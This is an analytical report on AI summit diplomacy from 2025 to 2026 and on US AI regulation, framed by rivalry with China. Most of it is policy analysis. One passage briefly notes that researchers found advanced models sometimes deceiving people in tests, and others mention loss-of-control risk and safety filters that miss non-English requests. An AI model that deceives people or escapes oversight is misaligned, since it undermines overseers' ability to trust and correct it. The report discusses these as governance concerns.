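His case against regulation was mostly about innovation, market power and free speech. He argued that excessive rules could kill a new industry "just as it's taking off" and that small companies already struggled with European privacy law. He suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, and said politicians should ask whether such rules would benefit the public or the company. He also objected to European rules on misinformation, which he saw as a threat to free speech.

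Without naming China, Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to keep hostile governments from obtaining dangerous capabilities. He warned other countries against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states, which he said would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". DeepSeek had made R1 freely available the month before. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, notes that the release led to a 17% fall in Nvidia's share price.

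Vance came closest to combining the two arguments when he said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He wanted the United States to keep its lead, and he thought that power stations and chip factories would help more than precautions. But he did not claim that a particular safety rule would let China overtake the United States, and his main complaints about regulation would have applied even without a Chinese competitor. Near the end of his speech, he said that focusing on opportunity did not mean dropping all concerns about safety.

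### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

The American government declined to explain its refusal to sign, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, and the available explanations are second-hand. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* quotes an official from a country that signed, who said the Americans objected to the statement's language on multilateralism. CSIS reports that they also disliked its references to inclusivity and diversity. Neither objection concerns China or the speed of AI development.

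Britain gave its reasons through a government spokesperson, who told the BBC that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Five months later, a minister gave the same explanation in reply to a question in the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). She added that Britain agreed with much of the statement and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

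This explanation fits Britain's earlier position, since the Paris statement omitted the security risks that Britain had put at the centre of the Bletchley summit. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was hard to tell what the government disagreed with. Unique Tokens quotes a person close to the British government who called the wording "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with an official complaint that the text did too little.

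The two refusals led to suspicions that Britain was following the United States. A Downing Street spokesman denied it, saying "This isn't about the US" and that the decision reflected Britain's own national interest (The Independent, *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'*, 2025). The public evidence doesn't establish whether a wish to stay close to the new administration also played a part.

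### Why China's signature meant little

China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who spoke for President Xi Jinping and said Beijing wanted to help set global rules for AI (Fortune, 2025). Chinese officials also criticised Western limits on access to AI.

The Paris statement suited those aims because it supported open AI models, cooperation between governments and help for poorer countries, and required nothing difficult of Chinese developers. China's signature is therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits on frontier models. Its signature at Bletchley Park was more informative, because China at least acknowledged there that such models might cause a catastrophe.

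### New names for the safety institutes

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had already spent much of its time testing models for dangerous capabilities, so its work changed less than the new name suggested. The word "security" also matched the government's stated reason for refusing to sign the summit declaration in Paris.

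The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, and resisting what the administration saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

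In this case, competition with China changed the purpose of a safety body. CAISI's later reports on DeepSeek and Kimi models measured how far the models lagged behind American ones as well as how dangerous they might be. Government testing continued, however, and the political dislike of the word "safety" also came in good part from the administration's broader opposition to regulation and to what it saw as censorship.

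### How much did competition with China matter?

Neither DeepSeek's release of R1 nor the Trump administration could have caused the new agenda, because the change began before both. Leaders in Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wrote that France had "deprioritized" the risks that had dominated at Bletchley Park. Trump won the presidential election that November, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

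Bouverot gave her own reasons to the Washington AI Network (2024) in July 2024. She said that talk of safety had "a tendency to focus on the risks" and kept people from being "on the front foot". After two summits of voluntary commitments, she wanted concrete results rather than more promises. She also doubted that red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and frontier models meant much to ordinary citizens, and preferred to discuss what AI could do for cancer detection, education and the climate.

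France's industrial aims explain part of this. Bouverot spoke at length about French start-ups and Choose France, an annual event for foreign investors, and said other European countries were eager to bring their start-ups to the summit. According to the Associated Press, the French organisers hoped the summit would make Europe a credible competitor in an industry shaped by the United States and China. GZERO Media's *France's AI Action Summit maps a European vision for AI* (2025) links the move from "safety" to "action" to European leaders' second thoughts about how early AI laws had affected competitiveness. The same concern soon affected the EU's AI Act.

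Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the downgrading of safety looked like a signal that France wanted to "charge ahead" without burdening companies. If he was right, competition helped push catastrophic risk off the agenda, even though France was behind the leaders. Most models of AI races focus on the leader and its closest rival, but a country further back can also weaken an international agreement if it fears that strict rules would preserve the leaders' advantage.

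Poorer countries had a different reason to want a wider agenda. Bouverot said that people everywhere she travelled asked for access to computing power, data and practical training, and called this "a very loud and clear message". At the summit, UN secretary-general António Guterres warned of "a world of AI 'haves' and 'have-nots'". Three African countries had signed at Bletchley Park, and seven signed in Paris. These demands help to explain why France added topics to the agenda but not why it removed others, since ministers in Seoul had covered both inclusivity and severe risks in one statement.

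Doubts about catastrophic risk explain more of the omission. Shortly before the summit, Bouverot said of the possibility that AI could escape human control, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She thought the Bletchley summit had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment". Others also wanted to discuss more immediate harms. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, had suggested that losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm was "existential" for the patient.

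But the scientific evidence had not shifted towards the sceptics' view. In December 2024, researchers had reported that advanced models sometimes deceived people in tests, and Bengio's report, which 30 countries supported, came out weeks before the Paris summit. Scepticism about loss of control is also a poor reason to leave out biological weapons and cyberattacks, since people could misuse a model that its developer fully controlled.

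The change of administration is the best explanation for the American refusal to sign. President Biden's government also saw China as a rival, yet it signed both Seoul texts and, alongside China, the Bletchley Declaration. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day that DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek's success can't have prompted his change of course. It probably made Vance's warnings about Chinese technology more urgent, but it gave the United States little reason to reject the Paris statement, because the statement was not binding and could not have slowed any American developer.

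Vance's speech also cannot explain what the statement left out. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU governments had the text ready for adoption on 7 February, four days before he spoke. American negotiators could have asked for changes earlier, but their reported objections concerned other passages. A Harris administration might well have signed the Paris statement, but the text would probably have contained equally little about catastrophic risk, because France had made that choice before the American election.

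## The New Delhi summit and the declarations of late 2026

The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, moved even further from catastrophic risk than the Paris summit had. Its declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, signed this time, and so did China. That autumn, after a summer of incidents involving frontier models, smaller groups of governments and companies again began to sign texts about losing control of AI. The most detailed of these is the Paris Call of November 2026, which neither the United States nor China signed.

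### A summit about using AI

India was the first country in the Global South to host one of these summits, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. India let in 300,000 people, whereas the Bletchley Park summit had been a closed meeting. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Panels discussed how banks, hospitals and farmers could use AI. Like the French government a year earlier, the Indian government used the summit to announce investment, with more than $250 billion pledged for infrastructure.

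The organisers chose seven themes, which they called chakras: skills, access for disadvantaged groups, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, shared AI resources, and economic growth. In the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), governments welcomed or took note of at least one project under each theme, such as a charter on access to basic AI resources or a collection of successful uses of AI for other countries to copy. The projects are all non-binding, and the short declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

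IAPS found that the declaration leaves out frontier AI and its risks, and the text confirms this. The closest passage is on "secure and trusted AI", where governments say that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important and recognise "industry-led voluntary measures", but don't identify any threat. Brookings cites this passage as a sign that safety still played a part in New Delhi. It also notes that Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of his international scientific report there, which discusses tests for dangerous capabilities and thresholds for acting on them. Governments therefore had this evidence available but included none of it in their declaration.

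The omission is more striking given what executives said at the same event. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that early forms of superintelligence could be "a couple of years away", and Demis Hassabis thought AGI could arrive within five years. Altman also revived his company's proposal for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

The number of signatories grew after the summit. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February. The embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture, and Brookings reported a total of 91 countries and organisations on 12 March. Russia and Ukraine both signed, as did Iran and Israel, which is possible only when signing commits a government to almost nothing.

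### Usage data and tests in more languages

AI companies made two promises of their own, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI among the signatories. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists three more Indian participants, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

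Under the first promise, companies are to provide anonymised, combined figures on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. This could be valuable because developers can see what millions of users ask their models to do, which governments mostly can't.

Under the second promise, companies are to test their models in more languages and cultural settings. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first commitment of its kind and attributes it to years of research and advocacy. Multilingual testing also has some value for safety, because a filter that blocks an English request for help with a weapon may miss the same request in Tamil, and a company that tests only in English wouldn't find out.

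Neither promise gives a company any reason to hold back a dangerous model. IAPS calls the New Delhi commitments a "retreat" from the Seoul ones, under which a company had to stop if it couldn't keep a model's risk below its threshold. The word fits the summit's agenda better than the companies' obligations, since the new promises supplemented the Seoul ones. But IAPS also reports that several companies still hadn't published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, which were due a year earlier. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention these frameworks, though the summit was an obvious place to ask for them.

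### The American offer

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the summit on 20 February (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that rules for AI must be local and that international bureaucracies would slow its adoption. He also said that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and "isolates developing countries".

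The last claim made developing countries' complaint about access into an argument against safety policy. That argument is weak for the severe risks discussed in Seoul. A rule requiring a handful of frontier developers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons would put no duty on a clinic or a school in a poorer country. It could delay the next model or raise its price, but lack of money, electricity and trained staff would still be much larger obstacles. Kratsios himself identified financing and technical skill as the two extra barriers that developing countries face.

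He offered help with both. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the new measures, which expand a programme for exporting the American AI "stack", meaning chips, data centres and models sold together:

- a scheme to include a partner country's own leading AI companies in the package it buys
- a new World Bank fund and loans from several American agencies to help countries pay
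- a branch of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, to help public services use the technology
- work on common standards for AI agents, led by CAISI.

Kratsios plainly had China in mind, though he did not name it. He called the United States the only "AI superpower" willing and able to give its partners real independence, and promised supply chains with little risk of hidden backdoors. He added that when rival countries announce breakthroughs, American companies recognise "the tell-tale signs of American innovation". He was probably referring to distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs.

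Rivalry with China explains the American effort to sell AI abroad better than it explains the American rejection of global governance. Chinese companies will struggle to win over a country that builds its public services on American chips and models, and a government looking for such customers has little reason to dwell on the technology's risks. But Kratsios objected to global governance as bureaucratic and centralising. Like Vance in Paris, he never argued that it would let China overtake the United States.

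Other governments wanted more independence than the American offer would give them. IAPS contrasts Kratsios's idea of AI sovereignty, which is to own and use the best available technology, with India's aim of building its own models and with Emmanuel Macron's praise for countries that "chose independence". Buyers have some reason for caution. Kratsios boasted that President Trump had scrapped a Biden-era export rule that placed India in a second tier of partners, but a later president could bring back such a rule. American export controls later took Claude Fable 5 off the market for a time in 2026.

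India nevertheless moved closer to Washington. During the summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for securing supplies of chips and the minerals they depend on, of which China is not a member (Nolan 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Joining commits India to the American side's supply chain more firmly than anything in the declaration does, even though India presented the summit as an alternative to a contest between two powers. In NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, described India as the country that most confidently says "We reject this dynamic".

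### Why the United States and Britain signed this time

Brookings infers from the American signature that the Trump administration may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary. The declaration's wording probably also made it easier for the United States to sign. American officials had reportedly disliked the Paris statement's language on multilateralism, inclusivity and diversity. The New Delhi declaration uses none of those words, and in it governments promise to respect "national sovereignty".

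Britain's signature is harder to explain, because the New Delhi declaration is no clearer on global governance or national security than the Paris text, which Britain said it rejected on those grounds. This makes the official explanation for the Paris refusal less convincing and somewhat strengthens the suspicion that Britain preferred not to sign without the United States. The evidence is only circumstantial, since Britain may also have wanted to support India as host.

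### China's smaller delegation

China sent a vice minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, to New Delhi, after sending a vice premier to Paris. It also brought a smaller delegation and made fewer announcements than in Paris. According to IAPS, Chen called for closer cooperation on global governance and praised open-source AI, but he mostly repeated earlier positions. He promoted China's annual World AI Conference in Shanghai but did not mention the international AI organisation that China had proposed there the year before.

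The summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday, which may explain most of China's low profile there. Reports beforehand also suggested that China meant to observe and learn without dominating the discussion. China gave up nothing by signing the declaration. The text supports open-source applications and cheaper access for poorer countries, both of which China already favoured, and it places no duty on Chinese developers.

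The United States and China endorsed the same text while disagreeing about whether global governance of AI should exist. Their signatures are weak evidence of whether either country would accept a limit on its frontier models.

### The case for a broad agenda, and for a narrow one

Most countries will never train a frontier model. Their governments need to know whether they can afford AI, whether it works in their languages, and what it will do to jobs. Brookings attributes the change of agenda to a widespread wish to share in AI's benefits and a fear of being shut out by cost, regulation or systems designed for other people. If a summit discussed only biological weapons and loss of control, these governments would be there to help manage a technology they hardly have. They would have little reason to attend, and any resulting rules would look like the work of a few rich countries. António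 Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in New Delhi against leaving AI's future to a small group of countries or private interests.

The case for a narrow agenda starts from the premise that few people can cause or prevent a severe accident. Perhaps a dozen companies train the most capable models, and nearly all of them are under the authority of the US or Chinese government. Many other institutions, including the World Bank and several UN agencies, work on health, farming and digital access. The AI summits were unusual because they brought governments and the leading developers together to discuss catastrophic risks, so time spent on other subjects takes away from a rare opportunity.

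The case for a narrow agenda is stronger on one point, because governments can raise access to AI at many meetings each year, but there are few places where American and Chinese officials might both sign a warning about frontier models. India could have broadened the agenda and still kept the warning. A paragraph repeating what ministers had said in Seoul would have taken nothing away from India's other themes, though some countries, perhaps including the United States, might then have refused to sign. The Carnegie Endowment describes New Delhi as the end of an arc that began with existential risk at Bletchley Park. Between those two summits, the number of countries signing rose from 28 to 87, partly because they had to agree to less at each summit after Seoul.

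India's priorities explain the omission better than the race between the United States and China does. India had no lead in frontier AI to protect, and it had planned a summit about adoption and development. The American position made it less likely that anyone would insist on more.

### The Paris Call

By September 2026, leaders were again signing statements about severe risks. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France was not among them. The UN Security Council discussed AI two days later. On 9 November, Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

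France had kept loss of control off the agenda of its 2025 summit, but the Paris Call lists it among the risks that governments and developers should test for, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Macron wrote that recent experience had already shown that AI's rapid progress carries real risks for collective security. His remark and the timing suggest that the summer's incidents influenced the Paris Call, although the signatories don't name any.

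The first countries to sign the Paris declaration were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the ten companies, Japan's Sakana AI.

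Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that Google, Meta and China did not sign. The United States did not sign either, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. xAI and every Chinese developer are also missing from both lists.

The signatories made three sets of promises. They will develop a common way to evaluate frontier models and publish the results that aren't sensitive. Developers will disclose the known risks of their models and keep a means of shutting the models down, even during training or internal use. Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

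| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the company promises | Severe risks | Usage data and tests in more languages | Misuse, loss of control and incidents |
| American frontier developers | All five | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, at least | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| When a company must stop | If it can't keep the risk below its threshold | No rule | It must be able to shut a model down, but no rule for when |

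CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak, and the wording supports the complaint. The signatories set no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk. Developers need to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could comply without changing anything. On incident reporting, the signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The promise to keep a shutdown mechanism is more concrete, but a company could still decide never to use it.

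The Paris Call goes beyond the Seoul commitments in some respects. Governments signed it together with the companies, and it covers whistleblowers and the removal of safeguards from open-weight models. Its signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork, so the older thresholds still apply.

The missing signatures may matter more than the vague wording. Anthropic and OpenAI signed without Google, Meta or xAI, which had made matching promises in Seoul. Those three need not fear losing ground by signing such a weak text, so competition alone is a poor explanation for their absence. The American government's absence is easier to understand, because it fits the hostility to international governance that Kratsios expressed in February.

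### The Manchester Compact and the UN's deadline

Britain wants an AI agreement that includes both the United States and China. In 2027 it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies to which both countries belong. In September 2026, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, was already planning to use the presidency to seek a global AI deal, with Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026).

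He gave details to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for what he calls the Manchester Compact:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
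4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham mainly feared that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He had asked Britain's AI Security Institute to publish its advice to him. The institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is also due to propose international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

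A G20 agreement would be more useful than the Paris Call because it would cover the governments of nearly all the frontier developers. But the G20 works by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could block or weaken the compact. Both could accept the first aim as a principle without changing what their developers do. The third aim would test their commitment, because they would have to let independent experts examine models that each country regards as a strategic asset.

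On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. This proposal is close to what Kratsios had said the United States would "totally reject".

### Geneva in 2027

Geneva will host the next summit in the series on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. The United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028, Swissinfo reports.

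Switzerland has named the 2027 event the Geneva AI Summit, without a theme word like the "Safety", "Action" and "Impact" of earlier summits. A Swiss foreign ministry adviser said the name reflects the country's neutrality. ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026) reports that officials want to highlight international law and fundamental rights, promote innovation and strengthen Switzerland's position in digital policy. They gave these aims in June 2026, months before the Paris Call, and did not include severe risks from frontier models. The agenda could still change. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* describes preparatory events, open to governments, companies and researchers, where those who signed the autumn declarations could ask for these risks to be put back on the agenda.

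## The China argument in American AI law

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States argue that the country leads China by only a few months, and that regulation would slow American developers and let China overtake them. President Trump and his officials have used this argument since January 2025 to justify removing federal rules and trying to stop states from writing their own. The argument has been much more effective in the executive branch than in Congress, which twice declined in 2025 to override state AI laws and still had not done so by early December 2026. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws for frontier developers.

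Those laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, which takes too little time to threaten a lead of several months. The China argument is stronger against proposals that would let the government delay or block a release.

### DeepSeek's R1 and its price

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) rates its performance as comparable to that of OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek released R1's weights and allows anyone to modify the model or sell products based on it, but did not release the training data.

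DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general model it had released in December. It gave the model problems with checkable answers and trained it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. While DeepSeek was training an early version, R1-Zero, words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common in the model's reasoning, which suggests that it was learning to recheck its steps.

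The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million was for V3. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculated it by multiplying hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses the same method for the later stages of training.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Final training of V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| Training of R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
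| Preparing examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training of R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek stated in the report that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Neither figure includes salaries or the price of buying the chips. The total is therefore comparable with the cost of another company's final training run. Many people instead compared it with another company's whole research budget, which made R1 look cheaper than it was.

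Investors reacted a week later, on 27 January, when Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, a record for any company, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*. Brian Jacobsen, an economist quoted in The Kashmir Monitor, said cheaper training could reduce demand for chips, power stations and data centres. Others expected cheaper AI to be used more, which would help Nvidia. This dispute over how many chips the industry would need had little to do with American regulation.

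Trump called the release a "wakeup call" and told American industry to be "laser-focused on competing", according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. He also said it could be a positive development.

R1 was good evidence that the American lead was small. But DeepSeek had nearly caught up at a time when no American law limited the training or release of frontier models, so R1 was poor evidence that regulation would end that lead.

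### Two orders in Trump's first week

The main federal requirement on developers came from an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers of powerful models that posed serious risks to share their safety test results with the government before release (Reuters, *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*, 2025), but they did not need permission to release the models. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. He set the reporting threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training, more than any model then on the market was thought to have used.

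Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office. The repeal cost the government a source of information about unreleased models and sped developers up very little. The Republican Party had promised it in its 2024 platform, months before DeepSeek released R1, because it said the order hindered innovation, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Repeals Biden’s Executive Order on AI Development and Use*. The platform also called for AI development "rooted in free speech". Trump kept a week-old Biden order offering federal land for AI data centres.

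On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, published as the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy and set three tasks:

- Officials had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and suspend, revise or cancel whatever stood in the way of that aim.
- The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.
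- Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an AI action plan.

The order does not name China. Besides dominance, its stated concerns are innovation and "ideological bias" in AI systems.

### What three companies asked for

The White House invited public comments on the action plan, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied in March 2025. All three wanted more electricity for data centres and wider use of AI in government, but they disagreed about rules.

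| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Federal preemption, in return for voluntary cooperation with the government | Federal preemption of state laws on frontier models | No request for preemption |
| Copyright | Freedom to train on copyrighted works | Freedom to train on publicly available works | No request |
| Chip exports | Controls that also encourage allies to buy American AI | Lighter rules for American cloud companies | Tighter controls |
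| Safety tests | Voluntary, through the federal government | Federal standards developed with industry | A stronger federal capacity to test American and foreign models |

OpenAI invoked China most directly when it asked for federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws. It described DeepSeek as state-controlled and warned that the American lead was narrowing. It also argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data and American developers could not. Google argued more from American competitiveness in general and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks.

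Anthropic used the same Chinese model, R1, to argue for more government involvement. The company reported that R1 had answered most of its test questions about biological weapons, even openly malicious ones, and concluded that the government needed to be able to test such models quickly.

China's progress could be used to argue for different policies, and each company asked for ones that suited its business. OpenAI and Google faced copyright claims and a growing number of state bills, while tighter chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

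### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's main tax and spending bill. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz argued that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China. The Senate version used federal broadband money to pressure states.

The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, as Engadget's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets state regulation and 'ideological bias'* notes. The margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn had just collapsed, and even Cruz voted for removal once the moratorium was certain to fail.

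Much of the opposition to the moratorium came from Republicans. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children online and to stop AI from copying the voices of her state's musicians. Several Republican governors objected to states losing their power to legislate on AI. These opponents mostly did not dispute that the United States was racing China, but they thought other things mattered too, and the moratorium offered no federal protections to replace the state ones.

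### The AI Action Plan

Trump presented the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025 at an event called "Winning the AI Race". DIGIT reports that the plan has 28 pages and more than 90 recommendations. It also reports that Trump called the contest with China "a fight that will define the 21st century". The plan opens with a quotation in which Trump describes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security.

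Trump's AI Action Plan, released three weeks after the Senate vote, links the race to deregulation. Its main sentence, quoted by Construction Dive, says companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if America is to keep its lead. The plan also sought to keep federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules while respecting their right to pass "prudent laws", according to Route Fifty's *Trump’s AI Action Plan targets states with ‘burdensome’ regulations* (2025). It did not define either term, so a state could not know in advance whether a law on catastrophic risk would cost it money.

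Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations* (2025) said the plan played down many of the potential threats from automation. But the plan recommended that the federal government test frontier models for national security risks, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The administration accepted that such risks existed and preferred to have its own experts test for them rather than impose binding rules on companies.

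### The December order against state laws

Congress considered a moratorium again in November 2025. A draft executive order against state laws leaked on 20 November, and the White House apparently paused it while Congress decided, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). The moratorium failed again, and Trump signed the order on 11 December.

In the first paragraph of the White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". He argued that American companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win it. He then complained that state laws form a patchwork of 50 regimes, that some force models to adopt ideological bias, and that some regulate business beyond the state's borders. The complaint about a patchwork concerns speed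 most directly. The only example the order names is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with frontier safety.

Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, describes the order as blocking state regulations, but a president cannot cancel a state law by decree. The order instead set several federal agencies to work against such laws:

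1. The attorney general had 30 days to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
3. States on that list would lose access to some federal broadband money, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
4. Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, would look for ways to override state laws through their existing powers.
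5. Trump's advisers would draft a bill for Congress to preempt state laws that conflicted with the order.

The draft bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. The exemption for child safety answered one of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. There was no exemption for laws on catastrophic risk.

The order's exemption for data-centre laws is hard to reconcile with its stated aim of moving faster than China. Local limits on construction could delay a large share of planned American computing capacity, while requiring companies to publish safety documents delays none of it. If speed had been the only aim, the White House would have targeted the construction limits first. It more likely exempted them because voters dislike having data centres near their homes.

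### Preemption in 2026

Members of Congress proposed preemption again in 2026, this time together with federal safety duties. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft also provides for audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months.

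The bipartisan draft's three-year preemption of state AI laws was a far better offer to the states than ten years without any rules, but House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

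In the same month, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic welcomed it as a small step, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposed mandatory outside tests for the most powerful models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed.

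By September some senators were considering a similar power. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Cruz was negotiating a safety bill with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Recent cyber incidents and a resignation at Anthropic had alarmed them. Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* a draft whose main parts are a legal duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state AI laws. Cruz had argued a year earlier that state rules would help China, so his part in these talks suggests that he opposed state regulation more than regulation in general.

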